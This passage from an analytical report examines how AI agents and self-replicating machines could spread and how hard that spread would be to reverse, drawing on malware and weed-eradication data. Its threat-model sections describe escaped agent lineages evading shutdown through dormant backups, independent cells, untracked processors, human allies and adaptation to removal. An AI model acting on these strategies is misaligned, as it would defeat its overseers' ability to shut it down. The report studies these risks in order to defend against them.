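Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could compete in nearly all cognitive work, including managing other machines and any new jobs that appear. When earlier machines replaced enormous amounts of work on farms and in factories, displaced workers moved into jobs that required thought, judgement or dealing with other people. People also remained in charge, since someone still had to decide what the machines were for. If AI could do all of this work too, displaced workers would have no other kind of job to move into. Agents had not reached that point in 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%, so people could keep finding new work and remain in charge for some time yet.

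The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, which is that gradual accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, include every feedback that makes matters worse and leave out those that would slow the process down. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without the strikes, elections, boycotts and revolts through which real societies resist. People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the belief that AI is about to take control could likewise provoke a reaction long before it happens. Jedlička doesn't promise that this would end well, and thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

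Christiano and Critch both include resistance, though the criticism is fair of forecasts that simply extend current trends. Christiano expects popular reform movements that mostly aim at the wrong targets. He also expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments can't do it without fighting both the companies and everyone who depends on them.

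Whether resistance succeeds may depend on when it starts. With d at 50%, automated firms hold less than a tenth of the market for almost five years, then reach half about four years later. Early opponents would have to persuade people to give up lower prices because of a danger that still seemed remote. Opponents who started later would have more evidence, but more of their neighbours would rely on the agents for food, income or medical care.

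## Could replication extend to factories and into space?

Physics doesn't seem to rule out machines that build more machines, and by one estimate, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. But nobody has built a machine system that makes all its own parts.

On the first three routes of growth, an agent uses computers that people have already made. A factory that copies itself has to find ore and energy, make thousands of different parts and assemble them. The growth equation still applies, and the spawn rate depends on how long one factory takes to build another, but a single missing part can stop the copying.

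### How much of itself can a factory make?

In engineering, a system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make, usually measured by weight. A system with 95% closure must import 5% of each copy's weight. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, contains the fullest early analysis. It adds that a self-copying factory needs closure in energy and information, meaning it must generate its own power and direct its own work.

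AI agents could help most with information. The NASA team thought people on Earth might have to run a lunar factory by remote control, and capable agents could take over that job.

Parts are harder, because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Take a factory with 1,000 kinds of part. Suppose that making each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that the factory can't yet make. Each of those requires m more, and so on, so the total is

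1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000/(1 − m)

The designers end up with 2,000 kinds of part if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach full closure.

Human industry as a whole passes this test, since machines, with people's help, already make all the world's machines. Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. This minimum size is still the main uncertainty, because a system as large as a national economy can't be sent to the Moon.

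### Why the last few per cent set the pace

Part of the difficulty is chemical. The NASA study calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed:

| Mix of materials | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of product, at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The NASA team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

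In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for 90% closure. Nearly all the digging is for the last 10%, which contains the rare elements. A designer can avoid much of this digging by using fewer elements, as the NASA team did.

Even with the right elements, computer chips would be hard to make in space. Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) explains that chips are difficult because refining silicon takes temperatures above 1,000 kelvin, and etching circuits takes sterile, tightly controlled conditions and sophisticated quality checks. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that imported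 components can remain critical even when a base makes most of its mass locally.

Needing even a small share of imported parts can severely limit growth. If a 100-ton lunar factory with 95% closure can copy itself in a year, each copy needs five tons of imported vitamin parts. Rockets bringing 50 tons of these parts a year could supply only ten copies a year. Starting from one factory, the population would double annually until it reached 16 and then grow by ten a year. After 20 years there would be 176 factories, compared with about a million if they needed no imports. Raising closure to 99% would bring the number to 764.

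Whoever supplies the chips can therefore stop the growth, much as a model company can stop agents that rent its model.

Some designers are trying to reduce the number of chips each robot needs. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a proposal to keep all the imported processors in one protected central machine. The simple robots around it would have no microprocessors and would dig and haul by following instructions encoded in physical media. Each new central machine would still need some chips.

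*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that lunar minerals plus some asteroid material would permit full physical closure if designers chose simple machines over sophisticated ones. This claim is about a design rather than a working machine, and a simple machine may also copy itself more slowly or do less.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 team worked out what a self-copying factory might look like. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unpack itself over a year into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs of basalt for the floor, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the edge. Inside, one section would separate the soil into useful chemicals, another would cast and cut parts, and a third would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply the power.

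The team assumed the study's two most quoted figures, the seed's mass of 100 tons and its copying time of one year. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much, and partly because the figure lay between earlier estimates. It then checked that mass by adding up the machinery, which came to between 63 and 146 tons. It estimated that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. Freitas and Gilbreath call these numbers crude and present the design as a proof of principle.

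The report also states that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years, but these are "working years", which take 20 calendar years in its table, and the figure requires all the factories to cooperate perfectly on each new copy. N factories working together finish the next one in 1/N of a working year, and the new factory starts contributing at once, so the population grows about 2.7-fold per working year. If each factory builds its copy alone, the population only doubles each working year, and output after 20 calendar years is 51,200 tons a year.

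Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc's plans for a plant where robots would build other robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. The company expected to quadruple the plant's output in five years while doubling the staff. More than four decades later, making robots still depends on mines, chip plants and gear makers that employ people, so automating robot assembly has not produced a system that can grow by itself.

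### Could industry double every year?

A whole economy on Earth avoids most of the closure problem because it already contains the mines and the chip plants. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) identifies workers as the missing part. Companies today have little reason to add factories faster than the workforce grows. If AI could do all human cognitive work, Binder argues, it could also control robots, and the economy could manufacture its own workers.

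To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, he used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. A method devised by John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together while supplying one another. For example, suppose an economy has only one industry, with 100 tons of machinery that can replace its own worn parts and also make 70 tons of new machinery a year. If each new machine starts work immediately, the stock doubles in about a year.

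For the whole economy, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years once he includes construction delays. This assumes that nearly all output goes into growth, leaving almost nothing for consumers. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces.

A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because they make up a small share of output. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals wouldn't slow growth much. Giving up fossil fuels would have a larger effect, bringing the doubling time closer to two years.

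Growth would also be slower in the early years, because there are few robots now and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

One objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This argument holds if most people can learn the remaining task, but it is much weaker for a task like maintaining the most advanced chip-making equipment, where workers retrained from other jobs would be of little use for years.

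The tables' industry-wide totals, such as how much the electronics industry buys, may also hide a component that only a few factories in the world can make. In reply to a different worry, that the tables describe old methods, Binder points out that firms would redesign production around robots and so grow faster. Both effects are plausible, and the calculation can't show which is larger.

All of this also depends on AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder doesn't think current systems are close, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His estimate is best read as what would follow from such AI, and does not cover when that AI might arrive.

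### How many robots are there now?

Robot production is starting from a small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but mostly to supply researchers and marketing departments, because most humanoids couldn't yet do much useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are far more useful in factories, but their output was doubling only every eight years.

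The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière analysed needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. This is a milder form of the vitamin problem, because reducers don't need the cleanrooms that chips do and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding production.

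New factories also take time to build, typically six to nine months in China if money is no object and two years or more in the West. Wartime urgency can make production grow much faster. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it.

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million robots working around the clock would do the work of about 40 million people on 40-hour weeks, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work.

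Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of the arrival of human-level AI. The two estimates are closer than they look, since Binder counts robots of all kinds. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect such robots to become crucial, but only after factories have deployed many capable machines. So for the first few years after a breakthrough, the number of robots would probably depend on gear makers and building sites, which people run and governments can inspect.

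### Grey goo

The most famous fear about self-copying machines is about very small ones. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that they would run out of chemicals long before then. Drexler used the example to show that such growth has limits, but he also warned that tough machines able to feed on almost anything could destroy all life in days, a danger he called "grey goo".

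In 2004 Eric Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", because the fear it caused was hindering harmless research. That year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. They said a desktop factory with fixed machines and conveyor belts would be simpler and more efficient, and couldn't spread out of control because it couldn't move or gather its own raw materials.

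This is a good reason to expect that grey goo won't arise by accident, but it doesn't rule out someone building a replicator as a weapon, if that is possible. The chemist Richard Smalley thought it wasn't, at least for machines whose abilities went far beyond those of living things. Bacteria show that full closure is possible in something too small to see, though they have no metal parts or chips and have had billions of years to evolve.

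*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* argues that the fear is exaggerated but that designers still owe the public a robust answer to it. For the larger machines in this section, the most useful safeguard is to make them rely on parts they can't make themselves. A factory that can't make its own processors will stop copying itself when its supply runs out, regardless of its software.

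### Why exponential growth has to end

Closure determines whether a factory can copy itself, but even a factory with perfect closure can't grow exponentially for long. A 100-ton factory that doubled every year would weigh as much as the Moon after about 60 years. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that three billion seeds would cover the whole lunar surface. One seed would reach that number in fewer than 32 doublings.

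After that, growth depends on reaching new material, and nothing travels faster than light. If machines spread outwards in all directions at a constant speed v, then after t years they have reached a sphere with a radius of vt and a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

Doubling the time multiplies the volume by eight. That is still rapid growth, but the volume takes longer and longer to double, because each doubling requires the elapsed time to grow by 26%. At half the speed of light:

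| Years since departure | Radius in light-years | Volume in cubic light-years | Further years until the volume doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 520 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 520,000 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 520 million | 260 |

Machines that doubled every year would run out of room almost at once, and from then on only those near the edge of the occupied region would have anywhere to send their copies. In our galaxy, growth would slow further after about a thousand years at this speed, because the machines would reach the top and bottom of the disc of stars, which is only around a thousand light-years thick.

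### Could machines reach other stars?

A probe that copied itself at another star would have to make every part itself or carry the parts it couldn't make. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a probe that could make 70% of its own mass. The first probes would carry microchips and solar cells for their descendants, and the lineage would end when those ran out. Robert Freitas's 1980 design had no such limit, but its seed factory weighed over 400 tons and would spend 500 years building up an industry before it launched new probes.

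Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that launching probes to every galaxy we can still reach would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spanned a star system, and that humanity could probably do it in the foreseeable future. In their plan, machines would spend about 32 years dismantling Mercury and using the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would power the launches, and each probe would copy itself on arrival and spread through its new galaxy.

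Most of the plan's difficulty lies in its assumptions. Exponential growth makes dismantling a planet look easy, because the machines doing the work also build more machines. Without full closure, somebody would have to make chips for a planet-sized population of machines. The plan is evidence that there is enough energy and raw material, which was far from obvious, but it leaves open whether anyone can build the first replicator.

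Some specialists doubt that replication could extend into space. The space analyst Morris Jones told a 2017 congress that self-replicating starships are probably impossible to build or impractical, even for an advanced civilisation, according to Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*. In 1981, the physicist Frank Tipler had argued that we are alone, because if other civilisations existed, their self-replicating probes should have reached us by now. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that intelligent beings would see the danger of such probes and refuse to build them.

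The absence of visible alien probes is therefore poor evidence about whether self-replicating probes are feasible. We should expect to see none if such probes can't work, if nobody else exists to build them, or if everyone able to build them has chosen not to.

### Who would lead the expansion?

If probes can work, the speed of the frontier depends on more than how fast they fly. Let d be the distance between stops, v the cruising speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and b the number of years a probe spends at each stop building its successors. The average speed is

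d/(d/v + b)

| Distance between stops | Cruising speed | Years at each stop | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 10% of light speed | 500 | 1.7% |
| 10 light-years | 50% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 10 light-years | 50% | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 light-years | 50% | 500 | 40% |

If probes make short hops and stop for 500 years after each one to build copies, flying five times as fast barely speeds up their spread. They would spread much faster if they built more quickly or flew further between stops.

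In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that unless someone can enforce property rights over empty stars, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed remain near the leading edge. Colonists who stay at each star for a few extra years to build something they value would fall behind those who put everything into the next launch. If both groups set out together, the second reaches every new star first, even if it is only 1% faster on average. *The Great Filter* similarly argues that colonists who linger or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

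This is the same kind of selection as in the market that charged agents for every token, and it may favour colonists who burn up a star system's resources to launch a little sooner. Drexler noticed the same problem with replicators, which could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

But selection needs variation and many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model assumes short hops, whereas long-range plans like Armstrong and Sandberg's involve few generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations in hops of ten light-years, but only 100 in hops of 1,000. If the probes also copy their instructions exactly and keep the same goals, there may be little variation within a lineage for selection to act on, though separate lineages could still race each other.

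In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the outcome of space colonization depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. An agreement made before anyone leaves could reserve some stars or limit how much fuel colonists burn. Enforcing it after they leave would require catching anyone who broke it.

### Catching a runaway probe

Suppose a runaway probe leaves at half the speed of light, and ten years later someone sends a second probe after it at 0.6 of light speed. The first probe is then five light-years away, and the gap shrinks by 0.1 light-years every year. The second probe catches up 50 years after its own launch, 30 light-years from home.

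For a runaway with speed v and a head start of h years, a pursuer with speed u takes

t = vh/(u − v)

The time needed to catch a runaway probe depends heavily on how much faster the pursuer is. If the runaway flew at 0.5 of light speed and the pursuer left ten years later at 0.51, the chase would take 500 years and cover 255 light-years. If the runaway flew at 0.99 of light speed, even a pursuer moving at almost light speed would need about 990 years to make up the same delay. Early probes may be slow enough to overtake, but a late start is nearly impossible to make up once probes approach the speed of light.

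A runaway that stops to copy itself is easier to reach but may be harder to eliminate. If the probe travelling at half light speed stops at a star ten light-years away, it arrives 20 years after its launch, and the pursuer, at 0.6 times light speed, arrives nearly seven years later. If the runaway takes one year to build copies, the first ones will already have left, perhaps in several directions, and the pursuer would have to copy itself to follow them all. If building takes 500 years, as in Freitas's design, the pursuer would find the factory still under construction.

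## What makes an expansion hard to reverse?

An expansion is hardest to reverse when an agent's copies are numerous, run on machines with many unconnected owners, can restart from stored files, or do work that people can no longer do themselves. People have fought computer worms and invasive plants for decades and have often stopped their spread or removed most of them, but they have much less often completely eliminated those that had already spread widely.

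### Three grades of reversal

Reversing an expansion can mean three different things:

1. Stopping growth, so that removals at least keep up with new copies.
2. Removing nearly all the copies, say 99% of them.
3. Removing every copy, including any that aren't running.

The first two last only as long as defenders keep up the pressure. Take a population that grows by 0.2 per copy per day, as in the earlier examples, and suppose defenders remove a fraction f of it in one sweep and then stop. It returns to its old size after

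ln(1/(1 − f))/0.2 days

Removing 90% of the copies sets the expansion back 11.5 days, removing 99% sets it back 23, and removing 99.9% sets it back 35. Each tenfold cut adds 11.5 days, although the remaining copies are probably harder to find. Only the third grade ends the lineage.

A single surviving copy doesn't always restart a lineage. At the same rates, a lineage reduced to one copy has a one in three chance of dying out, while a lineage reduced to ten has almost no chance of it. Cutting the number of copies from ten to one therefore raises the chance of extinction far more than cutting it from 400 to ten.

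Defenders may also not know when they have removed every copy. If a surviving copy has a 2% chance of being detected each day, it has about a 5% chance of going undetected for 150 days. A copy that isn't running does nothing that would reveal it, so a long period without detections is no evidence that all inactive copies are gone. When Mediterranean fruit flies kept appearing in California after eradication campaigns, biologists couldn't agree whether they were new arrivals or survivors.

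### Worms that outlived their makers

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, used a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. By January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the fix. An industry group then took over or blocked the web addresses that infected machines checked for instructions, and the worm's makers eventually abandoned it. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

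The worm kept spreading after its makers were cut off. Infections in the 62 countries studied peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then declined at a fairly constant rate, with a median of 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about five years to fall by 90%, ten years to fall by 99% and thirty years to fall to one.

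Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no effect on how quickly infections declined. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than people gave up old versions of Windows.

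The decline was similar for VPNFilter, which infected internet routers. Trend Micro's *VPNFilter Two Years Later* reports that the number of infected networks fell from over 14,000 to 5,447 in a little over two years, or somewhat under 40% a year. Trend Micro expected infections to last until people replaced the devices.

Mozi, a network of hijacked routers and video recorders that appeared in 2019, is a more worrying case because it hardly declined. It had no central server, and each infected device could pass the program on. In late 2023 someone, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to shut it down. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) reported an average of 12,500 infected devices a day, within the range researchers reported in 2019.

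Half of these infections were gone within about ten hours, and the average infection lasted two days, so Mozi needed thousands of new infections a day to maintain its numbers. Nobody seemed to be updating it, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. It survived because vulnerable devices remained plentiful. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from four to 1,014, which Mohammed and colleagues tentatively attribute to people connecting old equipment. A lineage of agents could persist in the same way without being clever if it had a steady supply of suitable machines.

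Agents that carry their own weights would have fewer machines on which to run unnoticed. The Conficker and Mozi malware could hide on ordinary computers and cheap devices, but a capable model occupies expensive processors that someone is paying for. Internet providers may also have left Conficker alone because it had become harmless, and they would have more reason to act against dangerous agents. However, an agent might change its methods after its makers left, which Conficker couldn't do.

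### Time to detection

How hard an expansion is to reverse depends on how many times the population doubles before anyone notices it. The Toronto-led worm doubled about every 1.6 days in its test network. At that rate, it would grow about 76-fold in ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. Slow detection therefore does the most harm on the first route, where agents copy themselves without permission.

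Slow growth helps defenders only if they are looking for the agent. If an agent and each of its copies earn enough to fund a new copy every 60 days, and none fail, their number doubles every 42 days, so it changes little in ten days. But if they run lawful businesses, nobody has much reason to investigate, and after a year there could be about 440 copies.

Invasive plants provide the clearest figures on early action. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department declared an infestation eradicated after finding no plants for three years in a row.

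| Initial area, in hectares | Eradicated | Unfinished | Average hours of work, eradicated | Average hours so far, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

The success rate falls from 87% for the smallest infestations to zero for the largest, though only four were that large and some unfinished campaigns may have succeeded later. In each of the three successful campaigns against infestations above 100 hectares, less than one hectare needed treatment. So the number of plants probably matters as well as how widely they are scattered.

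Rejmánek and Pitcairn also describe a campaign against witchweed, a parasitic plant, in North and South Carolina. After 45 years and more than $250 million, the campaign had reduced the infested area by 99.9%, from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, but had not eradicated the plant.

Larger samples support the same conclusion. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) analysed 173 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, about half of which succeeded. Campaigns were more likely to succeed if they began within four years of someone noticing the infestation and before it passed a critical size. The study counted campaigns still under way as failures, so the eventual success rate may be higher.

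For software, the closest equivalent to the area a plant has spread over is probably the number of separate owners whose help the defenders need. The comparison is inexact because people have to search for a plant on foot, whereas an agent can reach another continent in minutes and a defender can scan a million machines with one program.

### Separate hosts, owners and countries

A cloud company can delete a thousand copies from its own servers in an afternoon. If the copies are on machines with a thousand different owners, each owner may have to act. Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of clearing any one site, independently of the others. Their chance of clearing every site is 60% for ten sites, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100.

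National borders make an expansion harder to reverse, because an order from one country's court may have no force in another. Palisade's chain of four machines spanned four countries. Borders matter most on the first route, where an agent takes whatever machines it can get. An agent that rents servers can also spread them among countries, but it has to find companies that will accept its payments.

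Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of independent agents. That seems right for the third grade of reversal, but reducing prevalence is what the first two grades require. They also argue that even rare agents could do disproportionate harm, as early botnets did. The harm depends on what the surviving copies can do. For example, a hundred copies cut off from money and processors would be much less dangerous than a hundred with both.

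### Downloadable weights and dormant copies

Removing every copy of an agent may not get rid of it permanently. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* identifies the ability to prevent a species from re-entering as the most important factor in any weed eradication. Nobody can prevent re-entry for an agent built on an open-weight model, so someone could release a similar agent the day after the last copy disappeared.

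The new agent would start without the old lineage's money, accounts and notes, so the clean-up would still have achieved something. If the lineage ran on weights stolen from a company, complete removal would be possible as long as the thieves hadn't passed them on. Downloadable weights mainly affect the first route, since an agent that breaks into a machine can often download the model from a public website.

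Copies that aren't running also make an expansion hard to reverse. Storing the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B costs about €3 a month at ordinary commercial prices, while renting processors to run it costs $120 to $190 a day. A lineage on either of the first two routes could therefore afford many backups, which use no processor time and attract no attention. Companies that adopt agents also keep backups, but defenders can ask the companies to delete them.

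A weed's spread is hard to reverse when its seeds can lie in the soil for years. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, modelled campaigns against two weeds, branched broomrape and chromolaena. The shortest possible campaigns would take 22 and 23 years. At the pace achieved up to 2008, the average forecasts were 62 years for one weed and 248 for the other.

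A stored model is easier to deal with than a seed in one respect, because some program or person has to start it. Removing every active copy may therefore leave nothing that would start it. But a single scheduled task on a forgotten server would be enough to do so. Devices in the Mozi botnet were still circulating their old instructions when Mohammed and colleagues studied them, and the botnet's makers could probably have revived it.

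### Adaptation to removal

Removal tends to leave behind the copies that are hardest to find. Suppose there are 400 copies, each producing new copies at a rate of 0.3 per day. Defenders raise the removal rate to 0.35 per day for 380 of them but can't find the other 20, whose removal rate stays at 0.1. If new copies are as easy or as hard to find as their parents, the total falls for about six days and then starts to rise. After 30 days there are about 8,000 copies, nearly all of them hidden, so defenders who relied on the falling count in the first week would have wrongly concluded that the expansion was being reversed.

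Conficker's makers deliberately adapted it. At first, infected machines checked 250 new web addresses a day for orders, and defenders could block them all. A later version used 50,000 a day, so defenders had to work with many more of the organisations that register addresses. People wrote that update, whereas the Toronto-led worm could already use advisories published after its model was trained. Adaptation matters most on the first route, because defenders are hunting those copies.

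Methods for removing a population can also improve. According to Veitch and Clout, the size of the largest island that New Zealanders could clear of Norway rats grew more than a thousandfold in about 40 years, to 11,000 hectares. A population that nobody can eliminate today may therefore be easier to eliminate later, if it doesn't grow or improve faster than the removal methods do.

### Lawful assets and human allies

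The owner of a hacked server usually wants the intruder gone. But if an agent runs on a server that a company has lawfully rented for it, investigators need legal grounds to shut it down, and the company can contest them in court. The second and third routes are therefore harder to reverse than they look, because everyone involved may have acted legally.

Qu and colleagues suggest giving courts the power to freeze or seize an agent's funds. That would work for a bank account, but a cryptocurrency network has no built-in way to disable a wallet. Investigators would have to obtain the wallet's key or persuade companies to refuse payments from it.

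An agent could also have human allies, such as investors, customers or admirers. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a service that agents can already use to hire people for physical tasks. An ally might keep a backup at home or restart a copy after a takedown, and could do so without believing that the agent was dangerous or even out of control.

Well-meaning animal rights campaigners stopped a plan to eradicate a small population of grey squirrels in Italy. Veitch and Clout regret this and expect later control efforts to kill many more squirrels than the original plan would have. Supporters of AI agents could have a similar effect if they delayed the agents' removal while their population was still small.

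### Dependence on the agents' work

On the third route, the hard part is replacing the agents' work, which takes longer the fewer people still know how to do it.

Suppose a payroll company would need 500 trained people to replace its agents. It still employs 20 people who know the work, and every trained person can train two others every six months. The trained staff would grow from 20 to 60, then 180, then 540, which would take a year and a half. If only five experienced people were left, it would take two and a half years.

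Replacing the agents is even harder when other companies depend on them too. A single company could hire experienced staff from its competitors, but that wouldn't work if the whole industry had to stop using agents at once.

### Physical distance

Distance matters almost only on the fourth route, where a runaway probe gets harder to catch with each year of delay. Even a command to stop takes up to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star system.

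### Could people shut down human-level agents?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could eliminate agents of roughly human ability that were running freely on the internet. Those who doubt it imagine related agents divided into dozens or hundreds of independent cells, each with its own money, suppliers and security, so that finding one cell would reveal little about the others. They point out that even governments with large resources have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks.

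They also think the agents could get processors. Many of the world's gaming and data-centre chips are untracked, and one participant in the debate reported renting 24 H100s without an identity check. If some countries tightened their rules, the agents could look for suppliers elsewhere.

Researchers who disagree reply that agents need processors to run, and that a lineage doing more work needs more of them, which makes it easier to notice. Even if the crimes that fund it are hard to prevent, it might be easier to stop it from spending the money on computing power. It would also face companies and governments that had been warned about it and had far more processors than it did.

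The cost of large models supports this reply. GLM-5.2's weights take up more than a terabyte, so holding them requires at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hundred cells would need 1,300 H100s, and renting them would cost roughly $80,000 to $125,000 a day. No agent in the public trials earned anything close to its share of that. A hundred cells running Qwen3.6-27B would need only one older processor each and would be much easier to hide, but they would also be worse at avoiding mistakes that expose them.

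AI agents could be easier to remove than insurgents because they need chips and electricity that companies supply, while insurgents can often rely on a sympathetic population and on territory that the government doesn't control. But agents could also be harder to remove, since they can be restored from a file, and an insurgent group that loses an experienced member has to train another.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who doubt a shutdown would work don't claim that escaped agents would control even 5% of the world's processors, and they expect chips to become harder for the agents to get over time. Their opponents mainly argue that the agents would remain too weak to compete with large companies. Both could be right, in which case people would achieve the first two grades of reversal but not the third.

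How much a small surviving population would matter is still disputed. It could matter a great deal if AI companies agreed to slow down for safety reasons while the escaped agents kept improving themselves. Governments able to slow down the companies might also be able to deny processors to the agents. But companies are easier to find and regulate because they have offices and employees, so some agents would probably escape the rules. To develop better models, though, those agents would need large numbers of processors, which are difficult to hide.

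### Could an AI system's goals last indefinitely?

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is likely to last for a very long time once reached. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors interpret the rules differently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, could remove this source of change. An institution run by such systems could store a detailed record of its values, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places. They conclude that such an institution could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

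Error correction helps AI agents keep their files intact. Suppose each bit of a 120-gigabyte file has a one in a million chance of changing each year, and once a year a program compares all the copies and restores every bit to the value that most of them have.

| Copies of the file | Errors that remain after the comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960,000 a year |
| 3 | About 3 a year |
| 5 | One every 100,000 years |
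| 7 | One every 30 billion years |

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A war, or a fault in the comparison program, could damage several copies at once, so the copies would need to be far apart and the programs would need to differ.

A more serious objection is that preserving a file doesn't necessarily preserve a goal. Developers can't store a current model's goals separately, because whatever goals it has are mixed in with everything else it has learned. Its goals may change if it keeps learning, but without further learning it may become less and less able to cope as the world changes. An agent's prompts can also change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, as happened in the arithmetic market. An institution could keep an unchanged early version to check its successors, but that version would have to interpret situations nobody had foreseen when it was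 made.

Competition could also undermine lock-in. A group that refuses to change may lose ground to rivals that adapt, and even a group that survives may split or gradually adopt different aims. This objection is weaker if one institution has no serious rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address what would be technically feasible, and leave open how likely any institution is to reach that position.

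An escaped lineage would be far from it. Error correction could keep its goals intact, but wouldn't pay for its servers or protect them from people trying to shut them down. Such attempts are the kind of intelligent action that the argument makes an exception for. Lock-in is a more plausible danger on the third route, where agents might come to run institutions that people could no longer change, or no longer wanted to.

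## What would prevent the spread or stop it early?

Several partial measures together might stop AI agents from spreading because their effects multiply, but no single measure is likely to be enough. A measure can make copying harder, speed up removal, or leave fewer machines for copies to run on and fewer jobs for them to do.

Take a lineage that makes 0.3 copies per copy per day and loses 0.1, so that each copy leaves three successors on average. If the measures work independently, and copying slows in proportion to the number of suitable machines, they change the reproduction number as follows:

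| Measure | Effect | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 |
| Harder copying | A third fewer attempts succeed | 2.0 |
| Faster removal | Removal rate rises from 0.10 to 0.18 a day | 1.7 |
| Fewer places | A quarter fewer suitable machines | 2.3 |
| All three | – | 0.8 |

Any two of these measures would leave the lineage growing, but all three would make it shrink.

### Securing the weights

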